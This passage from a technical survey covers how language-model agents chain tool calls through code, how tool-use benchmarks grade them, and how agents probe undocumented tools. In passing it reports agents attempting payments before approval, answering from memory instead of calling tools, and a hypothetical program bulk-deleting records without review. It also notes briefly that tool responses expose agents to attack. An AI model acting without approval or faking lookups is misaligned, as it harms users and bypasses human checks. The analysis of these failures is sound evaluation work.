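The lead of about 15 points over repeated tree search is large, but the measure is weak. A task counted as solved if the agent correctly called every tool on a reference list, regardless of its final answer. For the recipe task, the printed list includes a tool for finding similar recipes that the printed solution never calls, so an agent that followed the solution exactly would not have called every tool on the list. The published table also lists the same scores for another method, ConAgents, as for Automatic Tool Chain on this benchmark.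 This is probably a copying error, because the text gives 44.70% as the best earlier result.

CodeAct, proposed by Xingyao Wang and colleagues in 2024, also uses code. The model writes a short piece of code as its next action, reads the output, and then writes more. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Wang and colleagues' own tests, this raised success by up to 20% on tasks with several tools and took 30% fewer turns. On ToolFlow, however, CodeAct beat a single run of ReAct by only five points and did far worse than tree search, so writing code was not enough to produce the gains of Automatic Tool Chain. CodeAct relied on tools that a person had demonstrated, and it may have suffered more from unfamiliar response formats.

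Repair probably contributed as well. When Shi and colleagues varied how many rounds the model was allowed for its programs, success on this benchmark rose up to the fourth round and then levelled off. Extra rounds would have made little difference if the first program had usually been right. On film tasks that need only 2.36 calls on average, the model usually finished within two rounds.

The method also used fewer tokens than every alternative tested. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token.

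### AutoTools and functions written by the model

A program can call a tool only if someone has written a function for it that sends the web request, supplies the access key and unpacks the reply. In the version of the paper published in 2025, the model writes these functions itself. Shi and colleagues renamed the method AutoTools and the benchmark AutoTools-Eval.

AutoTools prepares each tool once, before any user asks for anything:

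1. The model reads the tool's documentation and writes a Python function with a description of its arguments and what it returns.
2. Software checks the syntax and compares the names and types of the arguments with the documentation. If they don't match, the model tries again, up to three times.
3. The model writes a test call, and the software runs it. For a tool that needs an identifier from another tool, the test calls both.
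4. Functions that pass go into a library, each with its test call as an example of how to use it.

The model then solves tasks by writing programs that use the library. It can write up to five in a row for one task, and variables from earlier programs remain available, so a corrected program does not have to fetch everything again.

GPT-4 produced working functions for 3,071 of the 3,211 ToolBench tools, or 96%, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B did so for 80%. GPT-3.5 needed an average of two attempts and 2,703 tokens per tool, which is little for a function that an agent can use many times. When Shi and colleagues removed the syntax check, GPT-3.5 produced 2,497 working ToolBench functions instead of 2,990.

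With GPT-3.5, AutoTools solved 89% of the film tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative and 63% for CodeAct. On ToolBench it passed 75.2% of tasks, against 69.8%. Its scores on AutoTools-Eval are the same as those of Automatic Tool Chain on ToolFlow, so they don't show whether the wrapped functions helped. Small models did badly on AutoTools-Eval even with AutoTools. Llama-3-8B solved 5.4% of tasks and Mistral-7B solved 10.7%, which rose to 16.5% after training on 34,000 examples of reading documentation, choosing tools and writing programs.

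In one printed example, which is very close to the film task, GPT-3.5 was asked for cover images of films directed by Christopher Nolan. It wrote a program that searches for his name, takes the first result, fetches his credits, keeps the entries with the job "Director" and prints their posters. The program worked, but the functions behind it have two flaws that a successful test call may not reveal. First, `search_person` is documented as returning a dictionary with an identifier and keywords, but its code returns a list of people. Second, if the web request fails, the function prints an error code and returns an empty result. With an expired access key, the program would therefore run to the end and print that Christopher Nolan was not found, and the model could identify the real cause only from the error code in the output.

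Of the failures that Shi and colleagues examined, 30.8% came from the model misunderstanding what a function returns, 44% from choosing the wrong tools or too few, and the rest from making up variables.

### Tool calling from code in current products

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer this approach under the name programmatic tool calling. Anthropic introduced it for Claude in November 2025, the same month Navid (2025) published a worked guide, *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*. OpenAI added it with GPT-5.6, announced for 9 July 2026 in the developer forum post *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, and also supports it in GPT-6.

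Claude writes Python and OpenAI's models write JavaScript, but the two systems work in much the same way. The developer marks the tools that a program may call, and the company runs the program in an isolated container on its servers. When the program calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses. The developer's software runs the tool and sends back the response, and the program continues. The response goes to the program and stays out of the model's context. OpenAI's container has no network access or general file system, so the program can reach the outside world only through the tools.

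Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget. If the model calls the tools one at a time, more than 2,000 expense items pass through its context. If it instead writes a program that makes the calls, only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent enter its context, which reduces the data from 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte.

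The companies report these savings:

- On complex research tasks, Anthropic measured a drop from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, or 37%.
- On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports about 38% fewer billed input tokens and no change in accuracy.
- Requests from Anthropic's customers that list 10 to 49 tools typically save 20–40% of tokens.
- Rogo, a company that builds financial research software, used 21% fewer input tokens for work of equal quality, according to OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026).

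These are the companies' own figures for workloads that suit the method, but Anthropic also published a result for a workload that doesn't. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the model makes only one or two calls in each turn. Letting it write programs left the scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%, because writing a program and starting a container take some work even when the program saves little.

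An independent test found larger savings. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, built a simulated company with 42 tools, including ones for billing, customer records and calendars, and fixed the main comparisons in advance. Three open models each did 119 tasks, with up to three program runs per task, and a checker judged success by the final state of the simulated company. Agents that wrote programs used 70–90% fewer tokens than agents that made single calls. Part of this saving came from the setup, because the agent making single calls had the descriptions of all 42 tools in its context, while the agent writing programs searched for the ones it needed. When a small model selected the relevant tools for both agents, programs still used 62–72% fewer tokens.

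### Success depends on knowing what tools return

Rai also ran the programs with and without a description of what each tool returns:

| Model | Single calls | Programs | Programs without return formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Programs clearly helped Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's gain was small enough to be chance. Without descriptions of the return formats, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with programs than with single calls. A program has to name the response fields in advance, whereas an agent that makes one call at a time gets the field names in the response before it needs them. Qwen barely needed the descriptions, perhaps because it guessed the formats better or made better use of its three runs.

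Rai wrote the return formats by hand, and most MCP tools lack even an output schema. A weaker model using such tools could easily succeed less often if it writes the whole chain at once. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises developers to leave a tool out of programs if they don't know its response format, so that the model can inspect each result.

The model also has to write code that runs. Patel and colleagues compared programs with single calls on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between November 2024 and July 2026. With programs, 11 of the models did at least as well, and their average accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.3%. Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 points for the other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, mostly because they wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break. These are older models, and the later GPT-5.6 models gained 4 to 11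 points.

The tools in this experiment only repeated the arguments they received, so in the tests of chains the model had to calculate each intermediate value itself. The results therefore show whether a model can write correct calls in order, but not whether it can handle real responses. Rai's smaller study is better evidence for a chain like the film task, where everything depends on identifiers that the database returns.

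Patel and colleagues' results are more useful for large batches of independent calls, which don't need each other's responses. Claude Sonnet 5 could write up to 70 single calls at once without leaving any out. At 72 calls it completed 75% of the tasks, and at 100 it completed none, while with a program it completed all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such limit up to 100 calls. For batches of fewer than about 26 calls, programs used more tokens than single calls, because the instructions for writing a program use a fixed number of tokens. The film task's 12 calls fall below that point, but real responses also take up space in the context, so with them a program would start saving tokens at a smaller batch size.

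### What a program cannot judge

The second line of the film program can select the wrong person. If the database contains two people called Ana Reyes, `people[0]` is whichever comes first. A ReAct agent would read the response and could notice the second person. The program could stop and print the list whenever a search finds more than one match, but only if the model thought of the problem in advance. The Christopher Nolan program has the same weakness, though it matters less for such a famous name.

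Other tasks need judgment that ordinary code cannot supply. If the user asks for the director's saddest film, a program can collect 12 plot summaries but cannot rank them well, so the model has to read them. When every call depends on the model's reading of the previous response, a program saves nothing. OpenAI recommends programs for limited stretches of work that need no new judgment from the model between steps.

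Models sometimes answer from memory instead of calling tools. Patel and colleagues gave them questions that required looking up many values and combining them, such as which countries have the largest populations. Several models wrote a program that printed the answer without looking up the values. The answers were often right, but a model that did this in the film task would miss any film released after its training.

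OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about web search. OpenAI recommends single calls when a search result should influence what to look for next. Anthropic lists search among the best uses of programs, and reports that adding them improved performance on two difficult search benchmarks by 11% on average, with 24% fewer input tokens. They can both be right if the model writes a new program for each round of searching. Each program can discard irrelevant text from dozens of pages, and the model can read the rest before choosing the next search.

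### One mistake, many calls

Suppose the film database also has a tool called `delete_film`, and a user asks the agent to remove duplicate entries. The model writes a program that deletes any film with the same title as another, without accounting for remakes, which often share a title with the original. An agent making one call at a time could make the same mistake, but it would read a response after the first deletion, and a person watching could stop it there. The program might delete 200 films before the model reads any response.

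Running the program in a container, which companies often call a sandbox, does not prevent this, because the container isolates only the program's own code. The tool calls still reach the real database.

A repaired program can do further damage by repeating actions that already succeeded. If a program is meant to send 12 emails and fails on the eighth, a corrected version that starts from the beginning sends the first seven again. OpenAI recommends tools that are safe to run twice, and in its sample instructions it tells the model not to repeat completed calls or take actions with side effects from a program. Anthropic likewise suggests letting programs call operations that are safe to retry. A developer can make `send_email` safe to retry by having it accept an identifier for each message and ignore repeated identifiers.

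*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* compared the two approaches on ten MCP servers and found that programs used far fewer tokens and less time, but exposed the agent to more kinds of attack. Tool responses and error messages can come from outsiders, and in a repair loop the model reads them just before it writes new code.

### Combining programs with single calls

Most of these problems can be fixed by having the model read a response wherever it could change the plan and using programs for the steps in between. In the film task, the agent would still make the first two calls one at a time, to check that it has the right Ana Reyes, and then use a program for the loop. If the return formats are missing, it would also call `film_details` once before writing the program to read the field names, which avoids the problem that hurt Gemma and Nemotron in Rai's test.

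Calls that change something need different handling. OpenAI's default is to keep writes and anything that needs approval out of programs, so that there is a clear point for someone to give permission. For the duplicate films, a program could compare all the entries and print the pairs it flags as duplicates, with their years and directors. The model or the user would see the remakes in the list, and the agent would delete only the entries the user approved.

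Approving 200 film deletions one by one would be tedious, and people may stop reading the requests. OpenAI's system can pause a program at an MCP call until someone approves it, but this has the same drawback if the call is inside a loop. A better approach is to have the user approve the complete list once and have the developer's software reject any deletion not on it. The software can enforce this rule whether the calls come from a program or directly from the model.

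## Judging whether a chain worked and finding where it broke

An agent that picks the wrong Ana Reyes still gives an answer that looks as good as a correct one. To catch such errors, a benchmark can check the final answer, compare the agent's calls with a reference solution, or inspect the data the agent leaves behind. Each method passes some bad runs, and a failed check rarely reveals which call went wrong.

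### Answers, paths and states

Grading the final answer is the simplest method. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that the data company Scale runs, splits the correct answer to each task into separate claims. A language model gives the agent 1, 0.5 or 0 for each claim, and the agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. Suppose the film answer has four claims: the title, the director, the release year and the running time. An agent that gets only the running time wrong still scores 0.75 and passes.

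An agent can also be right by luck. If `person_credits` returns only the first ten films and the longest is among them, an agent that never requests the rest is still marked correct, but it may fail on the next director.

Path grading compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence. ToolFlow, the test set for Automatic Tool Chain, used a simple form of it. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) reports a score called Tool F1 alongside the success rate. F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's tools that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's tools that the agent used:

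F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The agent that looked up the wrong Ana Reyes used all three reference tools and no others, so its F1 is 1. If the database also had a tool called `directed_films`, which takes a `person_id` and returns only the films that person directed, an agent could use it instead of `person_credits` and get the right answer with less work. But only two of that agent's three tools would be in the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.67, lower than the scores of the agent that looked up the wrong person.

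Many realistic tasks have several good routes like this. AppWorld is a simulation of everyday apps, with 457 functions and 750 tasks. According to *ToolSearcher* (2026), one of its main test sets has no labels for the correct tools because a task can have several good routes. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes how AppWorld grades agents with small programs that test the state of the apps afterwards.

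State grading accepts any sequence of calls that reaches the right final state, but it can't grade the film task as written, because every call only reads data and the database looks the same whether the agent was right, wrong or did nothing. If the user also wants the film on a watchlist, a program can check that the right `film_id` is there. That check would still pass an agent that saved the right film but told the user the wrong running time.

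Newer benchmarks therefore combine several checks. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, simulate 35 services, including Gmail and Stripe, and grade each attempt in up to four ways:

- A program tests required facts about the final state.
- A language model compares the agent's changes with those of a reference solution and looks for unrelated damage.
- A language model compares the agent's final message with a reference message.
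- A language model checks whether the agent followed instructions about how to do the work.

An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. Human reviewers agreed with the language models on 97.5% of the checks on changes, 92% of those on final messages and 100% of those on instructions. Yang and colleagues estimate that their programs also wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before the team corrected the programs, so a gap of a point or two between models on a less carefully checked benchmark may not reflect a real difference.

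### Breaking a rule on the way to the right result

Even a perfect check of the final state can miss harm done along the way. An agent might delete a film from a database, notice the mistake and add it back. The database would end up correct, but anyone who searched for the film in between would not have found it.

In a payments company, such lapses can cost money or break the law. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 tasks based on one such company's procedures. An agent must reach the customer's goal, obey the rules throughout, and leave protected records alone. In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays a $60 bill from it breaks the rule at once, even if a later refund restores the balance.

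Checking only whether the agent reached the goal overrates some models more than others. Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal in 42.0% of runs but met all three conditions in only 32.7%. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the figures were 64.7% and 61.3%, and for Claude Opus 5 both were 64.0%. Qwen's gap comes from 14 runs. In eight of them, the agent attempted a transaction before it had approval, and the system blocked it. Those attempts did no damage, so the size of the gap depends partly on whether they count as failures. They probably should, because another system might not have blocked them.

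### Three coverage scores

A verdict of "failed" doesn't help anyone repair a chain. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, a paper mainly about letting a model try its tools before its tasks begin, propose three scores that help to locate the fault. For each task, they list the requirements an agent has to meet, along with the calls that would meet each one and the constraints on their arguments. A requirement counts only once the user has asked for it. Each requirement g then faces three tests, each stricter than the last:

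- r_g = 1 if a suitable call returned a response that was neither empty nor an error.
- p_g = 1 if that call's arguments also met every constraint that a program can check directly.
- b_g = 1 if every listed argument was also traceable to a fixed value or to an earlier output.

A requirement that fails a test gets 0 for it. With N requirements, the scores are the averages

R = (1/N) Σ r_g

P = (1/N) Σ p_g

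B = (1/N) Σ b_g

The three measures are response coverage (R), argument-constraint coverage (P) and binding coverage (B). A requirement can pass a later test only if it passed the earlier ones, so B ≤ P ≤ R.

Suppose `film_details` also takes a `version`, because some films have a longer director's cut, and the user wants the running times of the cinema versions. The film task has 14 requirements, one for each call. A program can directly check the name "Ana Reyes" and the version "cinema", while the identifiers fall under the third test. Here is an invented run with three kinds of fault:

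| Calls | What happened | r | p | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_person` | returned the identifier 5120 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `person_credits` | used 5120 and returned the list of films | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 × `film_details` | correct | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 × `film_details` | asked for the director's cut | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 × `film_details` | used a `film_id` that appears in no earlier response | 1 | 1 | 0 |
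| 1 × `film_details` | timed out, and the agent did not retry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 13 | 11 | 10 |

So R = 13/14 ≈ 0.93, P = 11/14 ≈ 0.79 and B = 10/14 ≈ 0.71. The differences suggest separate repairs. R is below 1 because of the timeout, which a retry might have fixed. P is lower than R because the agent twice ignored what the user wanted, and B is lower than P because the agent miscopied or made up an identifier. The final answer could still be right, as long as the longest film is among the eight correct ones and none of the wrong running times is longer.

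A recorded run shows the same kind of fault. The agent had to convert 15,400 pounds into dollars and set a travel budget. It looked up the exchange rate but then set the budget to 15,400, without converting the amount. Both steps returned normal responses, so R was 1, but P was 0.5.

The scores miss some errors. If the agent picks the wrong Ana Reyes, her identifier still comes from an earlier output, so every later call can count as traceable unless the annotation specifies which person is right. The scores also miss some premature actions. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, an agent ordered ten shares before the user had given a quantity, and corrected the order later. It failed the task but scored 1 on all three measures.

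### How well coverage separates success from failure

Mao and colleagues tested the scores on 800 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a user makes several requests in turn. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated successful runs from failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a score that is no better than chance and 1 for perfect separation.

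| Model | R | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.827 | 0.849 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.846 | 0.859 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.590 | 0.655 | 0.642 |

Argument coverage is the best score for separating successful runs from failed ones for most models, but all three scores work less well for stronger models. Mao and colleagues say this is probably because strong models already satisfy most constraints, so their successes and failures look more alike. Mean argument coverage was 0.79 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.59 for Qwen3-8B.

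Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed only 41.75% of the tasks. BFCL requires the right state and responses after every request, so one missed step makes a task fail but barely lowers its coverage. An extra call that changes the state can also make a task fail without affecting coverage. Missed steps and extra calls probably matter more as models improve, because fewer of the models' failures come from plainly wrong arguments.

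Argument coverage follows changes in the result. When Mao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash examples of what its tools return, 121 tasks went from failure to success, and their average coverage rose by 0.165. Another 58 tasks went from success to failure, and their average coverage fell by 0.225. Average coverage hardly changed on the 618 tasks whose results stayed the same. This makes the scores more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for predicting whether a single run succeeded. The scores also take work to prepare because someone has to list each task's requirements. Language models wrote the first drafts of these lists.

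### Telling the agent the correct next tool

Much of the work on planning assumes that choosing the next tool is the hard part. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* by telling agents the right tool to call at every turn.

The researchers started from H-EPM, a method that records which tools followed which in past successes and suggests two tools for the next step. In the test condition, they replaced H-EPM's suggestions with the correct tool. The agent could still ignore the suggestion and had to supply the arguments itself. They ran three open models, three times each, on 207 scenarios from ToolSandbox, a simulated phone assistant with 34 tools for things like reminders, messages and settings.

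ToolSandbox grades a run by how closely it matches a list of milestones, which are events that must happen. The score drops to zero if the run hits a "minefield", an event that must not happen. These are average scores between 0 and 1, not shares of tasks completed:

| Condition | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| H-EPM's suggestions | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
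| Correct tool suggested | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| No suggestions, told not to give up | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |

The correct tool helped all three models, but less than one might expect. For gpt-oss-20b, a short instruction to keep trying the available tools before giving up helped at least as much.

Counting any score above 0.55 as a success, the three models still failed 148 of their 621 scenarios. In ten of these, only the final reply was at fault. Hwang and colleagues sorted the other 138 by the decision that caused the failure:

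- **Whether to call a tool:** 81 failures, or 59%. In 59 of them the agent left out a necessary call, and in 22 it made a call when it should not have.
- **What arguments to use:** 44 failures, or 32%.
- **When to call it:** 7 failures, or 5%, in which the agent called a tool before doing something the tool depended on.
- **Which tool to call:** 6 failures, or 4%.

The 4% is low by design because the agents had the answer. The number of failures that remained is more informative. The split between the other categories is less certain, because the researchers assigned any failure that fit several categories to the earliest decision, and the decision whether to call a tool comes first.

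In one run with H-EPM's ordinary suggestions, Mistral made an argument error. A user asked how long it was until Christmas. Mistral fetched the current time, which was in September 2026, but then looked up the date of Christmas 2024. It told the user that 622 days were left, when the answer was 108. It had called sensible tools in a sensible order, and the mistake would not have lowered its Tool F1 score.

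Scale's breakdown of failures on MCP-Atlas, which covers older models, shows a similar pattern. On average, the model called no tools in 36% of failures, stopped partway through the task in 26%, and gave wrong or missing arguments in 14%.

### Missing tools and missing information

Declining to call a tool is the right decision when the agent lacks something it needs. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-TALMS, a benchmark that tests whether models notice when something is missing. It has 906 real tools and 1,749 requests. A model could fulfil 575 of the requests, and the rest are altered versions of those, 599 with a key detail removed and 575 with a necessary tool removed.

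They asked each model whether it had the information or tools it needed, and counted "no" or "I don't know" as awareness of the gap. The two strongest models tested differed sharply:

| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: success | Claude: awareness | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 67% | – | 68% | – |
| Information missing | 31% | 42% | 36% | 18% |
| Tool missing | 25% | 70% | 28% | 6% |

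Claude detected missing information far more often but completed slightly fewer tasks, partly because a model can get credit for a good guess. For example, if a user asks how "the stock performance" was that day without naming a company, a model might treat this as a question about the S&P 500 index and pass. GPT-4o passed 33% of the requests with missing information after responding that it had all the information it needed.

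When the models could ask a person for help, both succeeded on 61% of requests with missing information, up from before. Being able to ask made no difference overall when a tool was missing, although a person could easily have done the job of many of those tools. When the missing tool was hard to replace, Claude recognised that it was missing in 85% of cases but asked for help in only 27%.

Newer models still have this problem. In one group of MultiVerse tasks, the agent must get a detail from a simulated user, such as the new time for a family dinner. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent never got a reply from the user, and only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts with a reply. Models consulted the user at rates ranging from 47.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 calls in every run, searching the services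 for something only the user knew. The same model asked the user when different software ran the loop.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much such information helps. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met all their conditions in 43.3% of runs. This rose to 70.0% when the customer's first message contained everything the customer knew, but only to 50.0% when the agent received the relevant company documents instead.

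### Scores in late 2026

Current models do very well on short chains and much less well on long ones:

| Benchmark | Reported by | Calls per task | Leading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Scale, leaderboard updated during 2026 | 3–6 | Muse Spark 1.1: 88.1%; Claude Fable 5.1: 87.2%; Claude Opus 5: 85.8% |
| MultiVerse | Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | median of 17 in the reference solutions | GPT-6 Astra: 70.0%; Kimi K3, the best open model: 52.4% |
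| BizAgentBench | Zhao and colleagues, October 2026 | average of 112 in the reference solutions | Claude Opus 5: 64.0%; GPT-6 Sol: 61.3% |

The top three models on MCP-Atlas are too close to rank. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, scores 50.1% there, so progress has been fast. The benchmarks differ in much more than length, so the table doesn't show that length alone makes tasks hard.

Tests that divide long tasks into segments give better evidence about the effect of length. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) tested agents on tasks they carried out by typing commands into a computer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 47% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol 44%. On average, Claude passed 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest model tested, passed 74%. At these rates, we would expect 0.88⁶ ≈ 46% and 0.74⁶ ≈ 16% of runs to pass all six segments, close to the actual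 47% and 16%. The formula for errors adding up over a chain works well here, at least for whole segments, since an agent can still repair its mistakes within a segment.

Partial progress is common. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra led and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of the 77 tasks (41.6%). Several weaker models earned substantial credit for tasks they never finished.

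Two well-known benchmarks provide little information about current models. *MCP-Universe* reported 44.2% for GPT-5 and 33.3% for Grok-4 in 2025. The public AppWorld results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page include 73% for an agent built on Qwen3-14B and 62% for GPT-4.1, both 2025 models.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these scores estimates how often an agent would succeed at ordinary work. MultiVerse includes only tasks that a strong model had failed without help, so it is harder than typical requests. MCP-Atlas is easier than ordinary work because every task has one correct answer, the agent sees only 10 to 25 tools, and there is no user to consult.

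A single success rate also hides inconsistency. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of its runs on BizAgentBench but completed only 40.0% of the tasks in all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 23% (0.613³), so the model handles some tasks reliably. The 40.0% figure is more useful to a company that needs the same job done correctly every day.

The software around the model also affects the results. Yang and colleagues ran 12 models in a simple loop and in four popular agent programs. On average, the programs made almost no difference. But on tasks that required asking the user, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. They also found that in AppWorld's code, a failure at the model's provider can use up the agent's allowed steps, and the benchmark then scores the attempt without accounting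 for the failure.

Success rates usually don't show how many calls a model made. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made an average of 191 calls per run on BizAgentBench, about 70% more than the reference solutions, mostly to look things up. If Zhao and colleagues had stopped it at twice the reference number of calls, its success rate would have fallen from 43.3% to 26.7%.

The largest omission is opaque tools. MultiVerse and BizAgentBench both supply accurate documentation, because their developers built the tools and the documentation to match. A model that scores 70% under those conditions might do much worse with a `film_details` tool that has no description and returns some running times in seconds.

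## Probing tools that come without usable documentation

A model that knows only the name and arguments of a `film_details` tool can learn about it by black-box probing. The model has to supply valid arguments before it knows what counts as valid, and it can get some of them only from other tools. A single response shows only what the tool did on one call. Probing methods differ mainly in how the model decides what to try and when to stop.

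### A probe, step by step

Shi and colleagues gave Automatic Tool Chain a probing procedure in May 2024. If nobody has documented the response formats that the programs rely on, the procedure finds them, one tool at a time:

1. The model invents a question that the tool might answer.
2. It writes a Python program that calls the tool and prints the response.
3. The software runs the program.
4. If the program fails, the model tries again, up to three times.
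5. The software reduces the response to a schema by replacing each value with its type, such as text or a whole number.
6. It stores the schema together with the working example.

Shi and colleagues call these tools black boxes, but in their appendix examples the model starts with the tool's web address, a description of what the tool does, and the name, type and meaning of each argument. Only the response format and a working example are missing. This is the most common gap in published tools, but the examples don't show how well the procedure would handle arguments that are undocumented or wrongly described.

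In one example, the model probes the search tool of the music service Spotify. It decides to look for albums, artists and playlists related to "pop" in the US market, and its program uses three of the tool's six arguments. The model doesn't test the other three, including one that limits the number of results, because the procedure requires only one working call.

A schema is much shorter than a full response, so it takes up less of the context. But it also leaves things out, partly because the software keeps only the first entry of each list. The appendix shows what happens to a recipe tool's response about 100 grams of pineapple:

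| In the response | In the schema |
|---|---|
| an estimated cost of 33.04, with the unit "US Cents" | a decimal number and a piece of text |
| a list of nutrients that includes 8 mg of phosphorus and 0.11 mg of copper | one nutrient, with a whole number as its amount |
| an empty list called `meta` | an empty list |

A model that reads only the schema could assume the cost is in dollars. It would also expect every nutrient amount to be a whole number, because phosphorus happened to come first. In the film database, running times of 118 minutes and 7,080 seconds would both become "whole number", which would hide the most important difference between them, the unit.

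### Tools that need another tool's output

The basic procedure fails for `person_credits` if the model has no valid `person_id`. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second pass. Every tool that works goes on a list. For each remaining tool, the model picks helpers from the list and writes a program that calls them first and passes their output to the new tool. If the program works, the new tool joins the list and can serve as a helper for others. The software goes through the remaining tools up to four times.

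Here is how this could go for the film database, with the tools in the least convenient order:

| Round | Tool | Tools on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `film_details` | none | fails, because the model has to make up a `film_id` |
| 1 | `person_credits` | none | fails, because the model has to make up a `person_id` |
| 1 | `search_person` | none | works with the name of a famous director |
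| 2 | `film_details` | `search_person` | fails, because the helper supplies only a `person_id` |
| 2 | `person_credits` | `search_person` | works |
| 3 | `film_details` | `search_person`, `person_credits` | works |

If the model had started with `search_person` and gone on to `person_credits`, one round would have been enough, because a tool joins the list as soon as it works. The worst case depends on how deep the dependencies go. Give a tool level 1 if it needs no other tool. For any other tool t,

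level(t) = 1 + max level(u)

where u ranges over the tools that supply t's arguments. If every probe works once its helpers are on the list, the model reaches each tool by the round equal to its level. `film_details` has level 3. Four rounds are enough for chains of up to four linked tools in any order, but a fifth link might stay out of reach.

In the second round, the model could also mistakenly use the identifier 5120 from `search_person` as a `film_id`. If the database has a film with that number, the call returns a normal record for an unrelated film. The schema would be correct, but the model would learn from the stored example that a person's identifier can be used to look up a film.

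GPT-4 probed 102 of the 107 ToolFlow tools with this procedure. GPT-3.5 probed 38 of 40 Spotify tools with the second pass and 17 without it.

AutoTools, the 2025 version of the method, tests the functions that the model has written in the same way, drawing helpers from the functions that already work, for up to four rounds. The counts for GPT-4 on ToolFlow and GPT-3.5 on Spotify are identical to those in the 2024 version, so they aren't a second, independent result. The later paper does show how much joint testing helped on other sets of tools:

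| Tools | Working functions with joint testing | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify (40) | 38 | 17 |
| The Movie Database (54) | 54 | 47 |
| ToolFlow (107) | 98 | 87 |
| ToolBench (3,211) | 2,990 | 2,655 |

The loss is much larger on Spotify than on the film tools, probably because Spotify identifies an artist by a string of 22 letters and digits, which a model has no chance of guessing. The Movie Database uses plain numbers. *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) includes a probe in which a model asked for person 12345 and got the record of someone born in 1919. A guess like this reveals the response format, though it is useless for finding a particular director.

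Probing all 107 ToolFlow tools took only 110,386 tokens, or about 1,030 each. Shi and colleagues report an average of 2,703 tokens per tool, but this is an unweighted mean of the averages for three sets of tools, one of which needed 6,012 per tool. Multiplying it by 107 would greatly overstate ToolFlow's total, at about 289,000 tokens.

### What a successful probe proves

A tool counted as probed if the program raised no error, which is a weak test. In Shi and colleagues' example of the second pass, the model has to probe a tool that returns the details of one album, using the search tool as a helper. The printed program runs the search and never calls the album tool. This may be an editing slip, but such a program would raise no error, so the album tool would count as probed.

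An expired access key could also go unnoticed, as in the Christopher Nolan program, because the printed programs don't check whether the service accepted the request. Unless other software catches the rejected request, the stored schema would describe an error message, and every later program based on it would look for fields that don't exist.

Comparing a tool's response with the model's request would help. If the model asked for albums related to "pop", the response should contain albums. This check catches refusals and empty results, but not a wrong unit or a list that stops after ten entries, because those responses look right. To find such problems, the model has to make several calls and compare the responses.

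### Varying the questions

In *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a method they call simulated trial and error, in which the model calls each tool many times. In each trial, the model imagines a user's request, calls the tool up to four times to fulfil it, and judges whether it succeeded. It then uses two kinds of memory to help it imagine another request.

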